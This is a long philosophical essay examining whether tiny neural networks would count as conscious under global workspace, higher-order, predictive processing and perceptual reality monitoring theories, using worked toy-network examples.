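Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's first condition requires a set of modules that process information in parallel. The two input units work in parallel and independently, but each does little more than pass on a number. The condition leaves open how much a module must do, so it is unclear whether this counts as processing. The input units are barely modules compared with those in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own example of a system that would qualify, an artificial agent built around a language model. One of that agent's modules rates observations by importance, and another draws inferences from the agent's beliefs.

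The second condition is much easier to meet. The contents compete, at most one gets through, and the stronger signal has the advantage, so the network has a bottleneck and bottom-up attention. The connections between w1 and w2 and the feedback to the inputs also give it top-down attention.

This top-down attention is very limited, because it always favours whatever is already in the workspace. In a person, one content may prepare the way for a different one, as when someone sees lightning and listens for thunder. Making w1 add 1.5 to s2, instead of subtracting 0.1, is enough to produce something similar in the network. The first content then stays in place while the second input is silent, but a second signal of 0.9 gets in as soon as it arrives. The original network would have shut it out. Butlin and colleagues require a workspace that can query its modules one after another to carry out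 complex tasks. The rewired network can make one very simple query, but it has no complex task to carry out.

The network's response to important signals is also crude, because it depends only on their strength. Giving the second input a weight of 3 would let a signal of 0.9 count as 2.7 and break through, but it would also triple every other signal on that input. The network couldn't detect that a weak signal matters now but didn't a minute ago.

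The third condition covers maintenance, manipulation and coherence. The network clearly maintains its content. It also has a minimal kind of coherence, because it never holds both contents at once and does not switch merely because the other signal becomes stronger. If the inputs change from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.9, the network keeps the first content.

The same stability can cause mistakes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini derive their conditions partly from what they think consciousness is useful for, including correcting errors. Suppose a brief burst of noise gives s1 a value of 0.3 when nothing is there. That is enough to switch w1 on. A real signal of 0.9 on the second input then can't enter the workspace, and the network has no way to detect the mistake.

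The workspace completely fails the requirement to manipulate representations. It selects and holds a content, but never changes it, combines it with another or infers anything from it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected that a few more neurons might be enough for slightly more complex processing, which can be tested by extending the example.

Suppose the network has four input units, for red, green, square and circle, and a workspace unit for each. The colours compete with each other under the rule above, and so do the shapes. Suppose also that in its surroundings squares are usually red and circles usually green. Each workspace unit therefore adds 0.5 to the sum of the unit it usually goes with and subtracts 0.5 from the sum of that unit's rival. With the two receivers, the network has ten units.

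Now suppose that the light is poor, and the signals are 0.50 for red, 0.60 for green, 0.9 for square and 0.3 for circle. Green leads red by only 0.1, so neither colour ignites at the first step, but square leads circle by 0.6 and ignites. At the second step, square supports red, whose sum is now −0.1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, and red ignites. The workspace ends up holding a red square, although the colour signal slightly favoured green. This is at least a simple case of manipulation that promotes coherence, because the workspace has used one representation to settle another, and the result fits together better than the initial signals.

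The fourth condition is that the workspace broadcasts information back to sufficiently many modules. With feedback, the six-unit network sends the result to every unit outside the workspace, including both input units as well as its action and memory units. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require less than this, since they judge that a conscious system would still be conscious if it gained a module that could send information to the workspace but not receive any. So the network fully meets this condition, however little the receiving units can do with the result.

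Some of the demanding requirements on the list may not be essential. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit to weaker intuitions about whether a system would stop being conscious if it lost top-down attention, or if its workspace could no longer make representations more coherent. Dropping these requirements would make it easier for a small network to qualify.

Other lists of requirements for a global workspace would exclude the small network more firmly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss one by Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai (2021). It requires every module to have a layer trained to represent the key elements of its domain, such as the features of visual objects or the meanings of words, and the workspace must have learned to translate between these layers. Neither the six-unit network nor the ten-unit one has learned anything. A list by Arthur Juliani and colleagues (2022) requires a set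 of modules that can change over time, but the wiring here is fixed.

These requirements exclude tiny networks, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject them. They doubt that anyone has shown that the human workspace was trained to translate in this way, and they see no reason why freezing a conscious system's connections would make it unconscious. They also deny that the workspace must contain rich perceptual detail, because they think a person who lost all visual experience but kept the vague feeling of knowing something would still be conscious. These judgements make the theory more plausible for people and other complex systems, but they also remove grounds for excluding the small network.

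The six-unit network therefore falls short of the four conditions because it can't manipulate what it holds and its modules barely count as modules. The ten-unit network can manipulate what it holds to some degree. A workspace theorist can reasonably reply that settling the colour of a square is too little manipulation, or that passing on a number is too little processing. But the four conditions set no minimum for either, so the theorist would have to add one to the theory.

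## Does the argument misread workspace theory?

The ten-unit network is a problem for workspace theory only if meeting the theory's conditions is supposed to be enough for consciousness. A defender can reply that workspace theorists never claimed this. SelfAwarePatterns' *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020), a blog post about Doerig and colleagues' four criteria, makes a similar complaint. Its author thinks workspace theory was meant to supplement the rest of neuroscience, and that judging it on its own comes close to attacking a straw man.

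### Did the theorists claim sufficiency?

Grossberg is the clearest example of a theorist who didn't claim to give a sufficient condition for consciousness. As Herzog and colleagues concede, he claims that all conscious states are resonant states but has not yet claimed that all resonant states are conscious, so their seven-unit network is no evidence against him. He may have meant to make the second claim one day, but refuting a claim he has deliberately held back would not refute him.

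Herzog and colleagues use the distinction to make a different criticism. Before features like resonance can guarantee consciousness, they write, "something has to be added". On this view, Grossberg's claims aren't false, but his theory is incomplete. Doerig and colleagues go further. When a theorist proposes a mechanism as merely necessary, they ask how much of the difference between conscious and unconscious processing it explains, because the missing ingredient may matter more than the mechanism. For example, human consciousness requires a supply of blood to the brain, but nobody offers that as a theory of consciousness.

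A theory that gives only necessary conditions can show that some nonhuman systems aren't conscious, but it can't show that any are. If all conscious states are resonant, a system that can't resonate has no experiences, but an octopus brain or a seven-unit network that does resonate might or might not be conscious. A theorist who names recurrence as the necessary feature also has to answer the unfolding argument, because a feedforward network could in principle produce the same outputs as a recurrent one from the same inputs.

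Some statements by workspace theorists fit the same defence. Doerig and colleagues quote a 2014 passage in which Dehaene wrote that, to be consciously accessible, information must form an organised pattern of activity in higher cortical regions, and that this pattern must ignite an inner circle of tightly connected areas. Both are stated as necessary conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote a 1998 remark by Dehaene and others that once people are conscious of an item, they can readily evaluate it, memorise it, act on it and report it. This leaves open whether anything that can do the same is conscious.

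Baars sometimes suggested that a place in the workspace isn't enough for conscious experience, even in humans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that in 1988 he thought a representation might have to stay there for some minimum time before the person experiences it, and that in 1997 he added that it must be in "the spotlight of attention". They set these conditions aside. A defender of workspace theory could restore them, but that would do little to exclude small networks. The six-unit workspace already holds its content until something displaces it, and adding a spotlight, as a second round of competition inside a larger workspace, would take only a few more units.

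Other descriptions of the theory are stronger. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini interpret it as the claim that being in the workspace is what makes information conscious, and Doerig and colleagues think that it identifies consciousness with broadcasting. If consciousness is broadcasting, there can be no broadcasting without consciousness. Doerig and colleagues compare such identity claims to the discovery that your neighbour is the anonymous street artist Banksy, which would mean that Banksy is at home whenever your neighbour is. But these are other people's summaries, and the remarks by Baars and Dehaene above don't commit them to an identity.

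A better reason to attribute some sufficiency claim to workspace theorists is that they need one to explain masking experiments. In these experiments, a second image follows a target image so closely that it can stop people from seeing the target. At certain delays, viewers see the target on about half the trials. Workspace theorists attribute the difference to whether the target enters the workspace. If entry were necessary for seeing the target but not sufficient, they could explain why viewers miss a target that stays out, but not why they see one that gets in. Seeing the target would also require something that the theory leaves out.

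So entering the workspace has to be enough for consciousness in a participant's brain, but it doesn't follow that it would be enough in any system. Flicking a switch is enough to light a lamp only if the switch is wired to it. Doerig and colleagues require a mechanism to be necessary and sufficient "to explain data about consciousness", and workspace theory might meet that standard for masking even if the six-unit network has no experiences. By their own account, no experiment has compared conscious with unconscious states in a network of a few units, so there are no data of that kind that the theory fails to explain.

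### Contents and systems

On this defence, workspace theory explains which contents are conscious in a creature that is conscious anyway, and the small network argument wrongly treats it as a theory of which systems are conscious. An analogy is the rule that, at a committee meeting, whoever the chair calls on has the floor. The rule identifies the speaker, but it isn't a test of whether a gathering is a committee. Three strangers talking at a bus stop aren't a counterexample to the rule, even if one of them points to whoever should speak next.

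The evidence for the theory fits this interpretation, because most of it comes from comparing seen and unseen stimuli in healthy adults, who all have a living cortex and years of learning.

*The substitution argument* (2020), a later post on the same blog, SelfAwarePatterns, gives a related defence. It says that, for a functionalist, these theories explain how consciousness arises in the systems researchers can currently study, and that other mechanisms might produce it too. The point about other mechanisms doesn't help against small networks, because it concerns whether a workspace is necessary for consciousness, and the small network argument is about whether one is sufficient. The defence works only if the theorist also limits the sufficiency claim to brains or things sufficiently like them, and then she has to decide how much like a brain a system must be.

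The philosopher Jonathan Birch examined this choice in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, where he considered whether we can use theories of human consciousness to determine if animals such as bees and octopuses have experiences. He thinks workspace theory is most naturally read under the *cautious interpretation*, which covers only adult humans who can report their experiences. On that reading, the theory has no implications for any system that lacks the full human network, including a network of six units.

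The cautious interpretation leaves much more important cases than toy networks undecided. Birch points out that it can't settle whether infants are conscious, or people in a minimally conscious state, who show only slight and inconsistent signs of awareness after brain damage. If a doctor found that part of such a patient's workspace still functioned, she couldn't use the theory to interpret the finding. The theory would be equally uninformative about machines.

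The *ambitious interpretation* extends the theory to any system with a global workspace. Birch thinks that an article Dehaene co-wrote on consciousness in AI hints at sympathy for this view. In a 2021 passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, Dehaene and his co-authors contend that any animal or autonomous AI system has to integrate its evidence and settle on a single decision. This is a claim about the problem a workspace solves, and a system might solve that problem without being conscious. But the passage also hints at sympathy for the ambitious interpretation, because it shows that they think about workspaces in systems other than humans. Doerig and colleagues rely on this interpretation when they say that workspace theory has an answer to the other systems argument. If a theorist accepts that answer, they can fairly hold the theorist to the same interpretation in the small network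 argument.

The ambitious theorist still has to decide what counts as global. Birch imagines switching off one of the "consumer" systems that receive the broadcast, such as the system for speech or the one for understanding other people's minds. He asks whether the remaining broadcast would still be global enough for consciousness, and whether it would be if both were off. He doesn't want to accept every broadcast network, because then very simple robots would be conscious, and he sees no reason to insist on the full human set. In effect, he relies on the same judgement about simple systems that Herzog and colleagues use to argue that the theory's condition isn't sufficient, but he uses it to show that nobody has said exactly what the condition is.

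More data from healthy adults wouldn't fill this gap. To find out which consumer systems aren't necessary for consciousness, researchers would first have to know which animals and which people with brain damage are conscious, and they hoped the theory would tell them that.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to avoid this circle in two ways. First, they ask what consciousness is useful for, and keep only the features that those uses require. They list four uses: selecting important information, making it coherent, coordinating different processes and correcting errors. For error correction, they cite a 1979 experiment by Ellen Langer and Lois Imber. Two groups, labelled "Bosses" and "Assistants", did the same complex coding task, and the experimenters told the Assistants that they were bad at it. The groups did equally well while they performed the task consciously, but the Bosses did better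 once it had become automatic. Baars's explanation is that people with conscious access to their own performance can check it, so they don't have to believe misleading feedback.

The experiment compares people with other people, so even if Baars is right about it, it supports only the claim that consciousness helps humans notice their mistakes. A machine might notice its mistakes without having any experiences.

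Their other method is to imagine changing one feature of a conscious system and ask whether its experiences would stop, as they did with the person whose working memory grows to ten thousand items. Judgements like this are plausible one at a time, but they cause problems when repeated. Someone who loses her sense of smell is still conscious, and would still be if she then lost her hearing. If no single small loss could end consciousness, a long enough series of losses would leave a conscious network of six units. Anyone who rejects that result must think consciousness stops or fades at some point in the series, and the method doesn't show where. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's fourth condition, that the workspace must broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules, doesn't specify the number.

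Birch uses Björn Merker's theory to show why it is difficult to find a less demanding condition and support it with evidence from unusual patients. Merker locates the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, which evolved long before the cortex. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein have extended the idea to insects, because a region of the insect brain seems to model the moving animal in its surroundings in a similar way. Much of Merker's evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex. He interviewed their carers and analysed thousands of the carers' emails. The children turned towards stimuli, and they seemed to recognise people and respond to them emotionally.

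This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from masking. The children can't report any experiences, and they have varying amounts of cortex left. Blindsight is also a difficulty for Merker, since people with it report seeing nothing in the affected area though their midbrain is intact. Birch calls the general problem the *dilemma of demandingness*. The evidence is good for a condition that only humans meet, and it gets weaker as the condition is loosened to include other animals.

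His own proposal does not rely on a sufficient condition for consciousness. He starts from the hypothesis that perceiving a stimulus consciously, rather than unconsciously, makes it easier to use a cluster of mental abilities on that stimulus. Researchers could look for these abilities in an animal, test whether they occur together, and see how masking the stimulus affects them. A workspace theorist could similarly treat broadcast as one sign of consciousness among several. A network that broadcasts and does almost nothing else would then be a poor candidate for consciousness, and the theorist would need no special rule against small networks. But the theorist could offer only more or less evidence that an animal or a machine is conscious, and no amount of evidence would guarantee it.

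### What counts as a module or a representation?

A theorist who does want a general condition can deny that the small network meets it. A wiring diagram shows which units connect and how strongly, but not what their activity represents. The diagram of the six-unit workspace would look the same whether its inputs were connected to a food sensor and a flame sensor, to two thermometers, or to nothing. In the last case, w1 would represent nothing, and the network would have no content to be conscious of.

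That objection is good against a network drawn on paper, but less effective against one built into a robot, as in the five-neuron sketch by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. If responding reliably to flames and using the response to guide movement is enough to represent a flame, a few units can do it. A defender who thinks representation takes more has to say what else it takes.

She might start with the modules, since each human module does an enormous amount of processing. The human workspace is also closely linked to working memory. Psychologists usually divide working memory into parts that include a visuospatial sketchpad, which stores and transforms mental images, and a phonological loop, which briefly stores and rehearses speech. If both were required for a workspace, the ten-unit network would clearly not have one.

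But that requirement is hard to justify. Some people report that they can't form mental images at all, and nobody concludes that they are unconscious. A theorist could require something more general, such as the ability to transform a representation in many ways, but would then need to say how many.

Another possibility is that conscious representations have to be rich. Baars pointed out that people who raise their eyebrows have little idea which muscles they are using, but can see the movement in detail in a mirror. The philosopher David Rosenthal suggested that experiences occupy a similarity space, in which an experience of orange is closer to one of red than to one of blue. The six-unit workspace has no such space, because each of its two workspace units is either on or off.

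These two kinds of richness require different numbers of units. A similarity space needs very few. A computer screen produces all its colours from three values, one each for red, green and blue, so three workspace units with graded activity could represent each of those colours as closer to some than to others. Representing a whole scene in detail would take many more units. Requiring that kind of richness would exclude small networks, but a theorist who requires it has to accept that the person Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine, with only vague feelings of knowing, would have no experiences.

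### Mechanisms and functions

In *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power*, Fahrenfort and van Gaal (2020) object more broadly that most of the criteria proposed by Doerig and colleagues depend on whether different systems are functionally equivalent. They argue that empirical theories of consciousness are mechanistic rather than functionalist, and that such criteria therefore don't help anyone choose between them.

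A neuroscientist might explain how human brains produce experience without claiming that anything with the same function must produce it too. Similarly, someone who explains how a clock keeps time by describing its pendulum and gears hasn't made a claim about everything that keeps time, so it would be unfair to object that a quartz clock does the same job without a pendulum.

The objection applies better to the unfolding argument than to the small network argument. The unfolding argument depends on two networks that respond identically to every input. The small network argument requires no such equivalence, and nobody thinks that six units could behave like a person. The critic claims that the small network contains the mechanism the theorist described. In the six-unit workspace, units do compete, and the winner's activity does travel back to the inputs. If a theorist says that a mechanism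 produces consciousness, it is fair to ask whether a tiny version would produce it too.

The workspace theorist can answer by describing the mechanism in more detail. *When philosophical nuance matters* makes a related point about the unfolding argument, that its proponents appear to pay too little attention to a system's specific properties when they describe its functions. A more detailed description of the human workspace might include the long-distance neurons that join many cortical areas and the timing of the signals between them, neither of which a six-unit network has.

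Such a description would exclude small networks, but it would make workspace theory more like a theory of human anatomy, which isn't how its proponents usually present it. In 2013, Baars and his co-authors argued that the workspace is a "functional hub" that draws on many parts of the brain, rather than a single anatomical hub. They thought it could in principle involve any neuron. SelfAwarePatterns also regards most advocates of workspace theory as functionalists, whereas Fahrenfort and van Gaal claim the opposite about empirical theories in general.

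Part of this disagreement is about words. Mudrik (2025) describes theories of consciousness as sharing a research programme of giving an explicit account of the "physical and psychological mechanisms" of experience, and cites Doerig and colleagues as an example. Competition for a workspace is a psychological mechanism in this sense, and psychologists describe it by what it does. Calling workspace theory mechanistic therefore doesn't settle whether a few units can have the mechanism, which depends on how much physical detail the theorist considers essential.

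Even among humans, it is hard to know which details those are. Doerig and colleagues reproduce a brain scan of a man who had much less brain tissue than usual but lived a normal life. They think explanations based on brain anatomy don't easily apply to him. He may still have had all the connections that workspace theorists care about, so the case doesn't refute an anatomical version of the theory. But a theorist who included the usual size or layout of the human brain in her conditions for consciousness would risk excluding someone who is plainly conscious.

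Other commentators doubted that the criteria were neutral. According to *Comparing theories of consciousness*, some thought Doerig and colleagues had considered only a functionalist approach. Doerig and colleagues had already said that a theory need not be functionalist to meet their criteria, and that the criteria apply to any theory that claims support from data. Their reply, *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* (2021), reports a consensus that theories should cover both conscious and unconscious processing, but controversy over the other criteria.

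In *Predictive processing as an empirical theory for consciousness science*, Seth and Hohwy think that a theory that identifies consciousness with one process will struggle to explain why experiences are so varied. They instead want theories "for consciousness science", which would systematically relate physical and biological mechanisms to the different properties of experience. Such a theory might explain why seeing feels different from hearing without giving any condition that makes a system conscious. No small network could then be a counterexample to it, but a biologist who wanted to know whether bees have experiences would need another theory.

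## How do other theories of consciousness fare?

Doerig and colleagues think that many other theories face the same trade-off as workspace theory. If a theorist describes the mechanism of consciousness as a simple computation, the small network argument applies. If she describes it as something as rich as human thinking, tiny networks don't have it, but she can't say which animals or machines do. The other systems argument then applies.

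Doerig and colleagues' dilemma resembles the dilemma of demandingness that Birch describes in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, but Birch's is about evidence. Doerig and colleagues' comes up earlier, because a theorist has to state her condition for consciousness before anyone can ask how well the evidence supports it.

### The table of thirteen theories

Doerig and colleagues summarise their review in a colour-coded table. A green box means a theory meets a criterion, and a red box means it doesn't. An orange box means that the theory faces either the small network argument or the other systems argument, depending on how one interprets it. They suggest that such a theory may be unable to avoid both arguments at once.

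They call the classification their own interpretation and describe the table as an invitation to discuss. They thank eight researchers for comments, among them Grossberg, Lamme and O'Regan, whose theories they criticise. They also group the theories by the main challenge that each one faces:

| Theory | What it links consciousness to | Main challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Darwinism | Groups of neurons that fire together and bind information | Paradigm cases |
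| Orchestrated objective reduction | Quantum events inside neurons | Paradigm cases |
| Integrated information theory | Integrated information | Unfolding argument |
| Recurrent processing theory | Recurrent activity | Unfolding argument |
| Global workspace theory | Broadcast | Small network argument |
| Higher-order thought theory | Representing one's own mental states | Small network argument |
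| Predictive processing | Predicting sensory input | Small network argument |
| Adaptive resonance theory | A match between expectations and input | Small network argument |
| Thalamocortical loop theory | Rhythmic activity linking thalamus and cortex | Other systems argument |
| NMDA theory | A particular type of synapse | Other systems argument |
| Attention schema theory | The brain's model of attention | Other systems argument |
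| Sensorimotor theory | How sensory input depends on movement | Other systems argument |
| Damasio's theory of the self | The brain's representation of its own body | Other systems argument |

A theory's place in this list depends partly on how precisely its proponents have stated it. Doerig and colleagues point out that someone could give attention schema theory or thalamocortical loop theory a precise computational form. That would make it easier to tell which other systems have the mechanism, but the small network argument might then apply to the theory.

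Kanai and Fujisawa (2024), in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, want a theory to determine whether any system, such as a brain, a hurricane or a computer, is conscious, given a full description of how its states change over time. Doerig and colleagues think that workspace theory, predictive processing and adaptive resonance theory can already be used to determine which other systems are conscious, but Kanai and Fujisawa disagree. For example, nobody has given "global workspace" and "broadcast" clear mathematical definitions, so deciding whether a computer has them takes judgement. Both verdicts on workspace theory are reasonable, because Doerig and colleagues have a simple, easily recognised architecture in mind, while Kanai and Fujisawa consider the theory as its proponents have stated it.

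Doerig and colleagues describe a "slippery slope" from specifying a mechanism precisely to finding a tiny network that has it. But a precisely specified mechanism can be too complex for a tiny network. A weather-forecasting program, for example, is completely precise, yet six units couldn't run it. A theorist could therefore escape the dilemma by proposing a precise condition that small networks can't meet, if she had a good reason for making it that demanding.

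They also write that asking whether a small system is conscious is "nothing other than the hard problem of consciousness", the problem of how physical processes could explain experience. This is in some tension with their purely empirical stance.

### Higher-order theory

Higher-order theories explain masking quite naturally. A viewer who misses the target usually represents herself as seeing the mask, but not as seeing the target.

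Doerig and colleagues consider the most permissive and the strictest accounts of such higher-order representations. If a higher-order representation is just the second stage of a two-stage computation, then any two-stage computer program is conscious. Suppose that unit A responds to red light, and unit B switches on whenever A's activity exceeds 0.5. If A misfires in the dark, B switches on, and if A fails in red light, B stays off. Because B follows A regardless of the light, B represents A on a loose enough account of representation.

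The same is true of nearly every unit that receives input from another. Kanai and Fujisawa make this point about deep neural networks, which pass information through many layers of units. If any transformation of a representation counts as a higher-order representation of it, then each layer represents the one before it, and all of these networks are conscious.

Evidence that doesn't depend on intuitions about small networks also counts against this reading. Doerig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people processed the meaning of words they did not consciously see. The brain needs many stages to get from marks on a screen to a meaning, so two stages can't be enough for consciousness even in a human.

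Kanai and Fujisawa consider a stricter definition, on which the second stage has to estimate how uncertain the first is. There is some reason for this, because researchers often treat a correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy as evidence of awareness. But many image-recognition programs end with a step called *softmax*, which does something similar. If a program gives "cat" a score of a and "dog" a score of b, its confidence in "cat" is

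eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where e is about 2.72. With scores of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the confidence is about 0.88. With scores of 0.2 and 0, it is only about 0.55. The last step therefore reflects how clear-cut the earlier result was. Kanai and Fujisawa think this is too simple to capture what consciousness is, since it would make most image-recognition networks conscious.

The other extreme is to take "thought" in its everyday sense. Two units don't have thoughts, so they are no longer a counterexample. But Doerig and colleagues argue that the theorist then has to explain what makes something a thought, and which systems other than humans have thoughts or something equivalent. When a dog sees a bone and runs towards it, people can agree about everything the dog does and still disagree about whether it thinks that it is seeing a bone.

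This problem seems less serious than the one about two-stage programs. A theory can be clear about what consciousness requires even if it is hard to tell which animals meet the requirement. The higher-order theorist needs an account of thought, but philosophers and psychologists need one for other purposes too, and she can use theirs.

*Higher-order theories do just fine*, Michel and Lau's reply to Doerig and colleagues, defends David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory. Michel and Lau argue that the higher-order state doesn't have to be a conscious thought, but it has to be thought-like, meaning that it represents things using concepts. They say that whether the small network argument applies depends on one's theory of concepts, and they doubt that small networks have genuine concepts.

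On an undemanding theory of concepts, having the concept of red only requires being able to sort red things from other things, which a single unit can do. On a demanding theory, it also requires being able to combine the concept freely with others, as people do when they think that blood is red or wonder whether Mars is. Higher-order theory doesn't settle which theory of concepts is right. But philosophers such as Jerry Fodor have defended demanding theories for reasons unrelated to small networks, so a higher-order theorist who adopts one isn't just adjusting her theory to avoid the objection.

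Rosenthal (2020), in *Assessing criteria for theories*, raised broader concerns about Doerig and colleagues' general project, three of their criteria, and their treatment of higher-order thought theory.

### Attention, prediction and resonance

Michael Graziano's attention schema theory starts from the fact that people track what others are attending to, using cues such as gaze direction. The brain has no direct access to the processes that control another person's attention, so it represents them in a simplified way, as an ethereal awareness inside that person. When it applies the same model to its own attention, it attributes consciousness to itself. The theory is *illusionist*, meaning it treats consciousness as a non-physical property that people mistakenly believe they have. Doerig and colleagues say that their criteria apply only if the theory also aims to explain data such as masking.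 The theory could explain masking by holding that a person sees the target when her attention schema models her attention to it.

They think the small network argument probably doesn't apply to this theory as it stands, because the theory requires a system to represent what attention is as well as what it is directed at. The argument might apply to a simpler computational version. If modelling attention only means keeping a map of where the system processes information more intensively, a few units can keep one. In the six-unit workspace, for example, the memory unit records which of two contents the network last selected, which is a map with two locations.

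Graziano has good reason to reject that version. He wants to explain why people think they have an ineffable inner experience, and a record of which input won doesn't describe attention. But his fuller requirement is hard to apply to other animals. A monkey may follow another monkey's gaze and keep track of its own attention without representing attention as something ethereal. The theory doesn't make clear how closely the monkey's model would have to resemble a human one.

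According to predictive processing theories, the brain uses a model of the world to predict its sensory input, and uses the prediction errors to correct the model. A person experiences the content of that model. In binocular rivalry, the brain infers a single cause of the input, either a cat or a house, and the viewer doesn't see the other picture.

A very simple network can also predict its input. One unit holds a prediction and another computes the error, which is the input minus the prediction. At each step, the network adds half the error to the prediction. If the input stays at 1 and the prediction starts at 0, the prediction rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the error shrinks towards zero. A shopkeeper could use the same arithmetic to forecast next week's sales.

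These two units don't model what causes their input, so a defender of predictive processing can fairly ask for a more sophisticated example. Doerig and colleagues have in mind a model of visual cortex that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, and they think that defining predictive processing by mechanisms of this kind still leads to the small network argument. If a theorist instead restricts predictive processing to the human brain, she has to explain which features of the brain's version are crucial.

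Some versions of the theory are harder to reproduce in a few units. David Rudrauf and colleagues give an important role to the three-dimensional, spatial character of experience, which the two units clearly don't model. Seth and Hohwy avoid the dilemma differently, by not identifying consciousness with a single process.

Adaptive resonance theory may face problems on both sides of the dilemma. Doerig and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 neurons could implement even a hierarchy of resonant computations. Grossberg can reply that such a network need not be conscious, since he doesn't regard every resonant state as conscious, but then we can't use resonance to tell which other systems are conscious.

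### Perceptual reality monitoring

Michel and Lau rely mainly on another higher-order theory, Lau's *perceptual reality monitoring*, which gives the higher-order representation a specific function. Sensory neurons can be active when what they represent isn't there. Michel gives three examples in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*. Neurons that respond to faces sometimes fire spontaneously as fast as they do when the person is looking at a face. Visual areas can carry information about objects that someone is only remembering. And when people expect a stimulus, the brain may activate a representation of it before it appears. A person who believed all these signals would constantly make mistakes.

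According to the theory, a brain mechanism called the *discriminator* prevents this. It estimates whether each sensory signal reflects the outside world, using cues such as how far the signal exceeds the usual level of noise and whether it changes with the person's intentions. The discriminator then sends its estimate to the system that forms beliefs.

Michel thinks the verdict refers to the signal without copying it, as a computer program can refer to stored data by its address. If the representation of a red dot is at address 101, the verdict amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now". The person then consciously sees the dot and strongly tends to believe it's there, even if someone has told her otherwise. If the discriminator sends no pointer to the representation, she may still see the dot unconsciously.

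Would a small network that classifies signals meet this condition? Suppose a robot has a sensory unit s that responds to red, and a memory unit m that activates s when the robot recalls something red. A discriminator unit d turns on if s − m − 0.2 is above zero. The 0.2 is a fixed assumption about the noise level. Michel considers a discriminator with a fixed assumption more plausible than one that tracks the noise.

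| Situation | s | m | Sum | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red object is present | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | On |
| The robot recalls red | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | Off |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | Off |

These three units can distinguish an external signal from an internal one, and a signal from noise, at least in easy cases. They would misclassify a burst of noise at 0.3.

Michel and Lau require both abilities and describe the first as fairly challenging. They also require the mechanism to send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions, and they consider this requirement the most important. The three-unit network has no such system, so it isn't conscious by their standard. In 2020 they thought no existing AI system met the standard either, whatever its size.

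Michel and Lau have a reason for requiring a belief system apart from excluding small networks. The discriminator is supposed to stop internal signals from influencing beliefs as external ones do, and it can't do that in a system without beliefs. But this reason only shows that something must use the discriminator's output. A single unit could do so by making the robot reach out only when d is on. Michel and Lau therefore need the belief system to be general, but they don't say how general. This leaves it unclear whether a network with a discriminator, a few stored beliefs and a couple of rules for combining them would meet their standard.

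Michel describes a more sophisticated robot with colour sensors, a discriminator and a general, rational system for forming beliefs. It might report that it knows that nothing red is there but still has the urge to believe that something is. He thinks this is as good a guess as any about what a conscious artificial system would look like. He also quotes Lau, who grants that intuitions about such a robot vary but asks whether the alternatives, such as "a simple network capable of global broadcast", are any more plausible. In effect, Lau uses the intuition behind the small network argument to favour his own theory over workspace theory.

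Michel and Lau say that other systems with the right mechanism would be conscious in principle. They think building one may be much harder than people expect, because it would have to work in real time and few materials may be suitable. They note that Swiss cheese, for example, wouldn't work. The only efficient design might be so similar to a brain that it would essentially be biological.

They support this answer with the example of a machine that performs exactly like a human and works the same way inside. That example is little help with a bee or an octopus. A biologist could test whether the animal separates perception from memory and expectation, which is much more definite than looking for a thought. But she would also have to decide whether the animal's reasoning is general enough, and the theory sets no threshold. The dilemma therefore still applies to perceptual reality monitoring.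 Its proponents describe the discriminator fairly exactly, but three units can form a crude one. To exclude small networks, they rely on general reasoning, which they describe only vaguely.

Michel and Lau also ask why the small network argument doesn't apply to adaptive resonance, attention schema and sensorimotor theories, since fairly simple networks could to some degree do what these theories describe. Doerig and colleagues had already applied it to adaptive resonance theory and warned that it might apply to the other two once someone defined their mechanisms precisely. The two sides therefore disagree less here than they seem to.

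More precise definitions would help, but experiments on people may not show which definition is right. Kanai and Fujisawa propose testing a precise theory on humans and some animals, then extending it to systems whose consciousness nobody can observe, much as scientists infer the composition of the Earth's core. But several definitions can fit the same human data. In a typical masking experiment, a viewer who sees the target is confident that it was there, thinks that she saw it and can reason about it. When she misses it, usually none of this is true. Theories based on confidence, thought or general reasoning can therefore all explain her reports, even though they have different implications for a tiny network.

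Doerig and colleagues did not claim to have settled the matter. In *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'*, they say that the hottest debate was about whether the science of consciousness needs first-person data containing information that people's reports leave out. This debate affects the small network criterion because a network of six units can't report anything. If experience can go beyond what a system reports, the absence of reports is not evidence that the network has no experiences.

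## Can a theory escape by requiring size, complexity or cognition?

A theorist who doesn't want to call a tiny network conscious can add a requirement that the network doesn't meet. Herzog and colleagues expected this reply and thought many theorists already rely on such requirements without stating them. The four they considered were attention, cognition, the number of neurons and the complexity of the network.

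### Attention and cognition

Herzog and colleagues model attention by adding one input from a second group of neurons, which may be very small. We can test this by adding a seventh unit to the six-unit workspace. When this unit is off and the inputs are 0.9 and 0.6, the first content enters the empty workspace. When it is on, it adds 0.6 to the second input, raising it to 1.2. The sum for w2 is then 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the second content enters instead, although its stimulus is weaker.

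If attention is just a bias in favour of one input, adding it takes one unit. Determining when that unit should be on is harder. The driver in O'Regan and Noë's example was planning her route, which means comparing routes she had not yet taken. The seventh unit does not make such comparisons, so a theorist who requires planning as well as attention still has a reply to the argument.

Planning is a form of cognition, and for cognition Herzog and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is better than most people at finding the square root of 2 but is presumably not conscious. The method can be as short as starting with 1 and repeatedly replacing the current number x with the average of x and 2/x. The first three steps give 1.5, 1.41667 and 1.414216, and the last is within about two millionths of the right answer.

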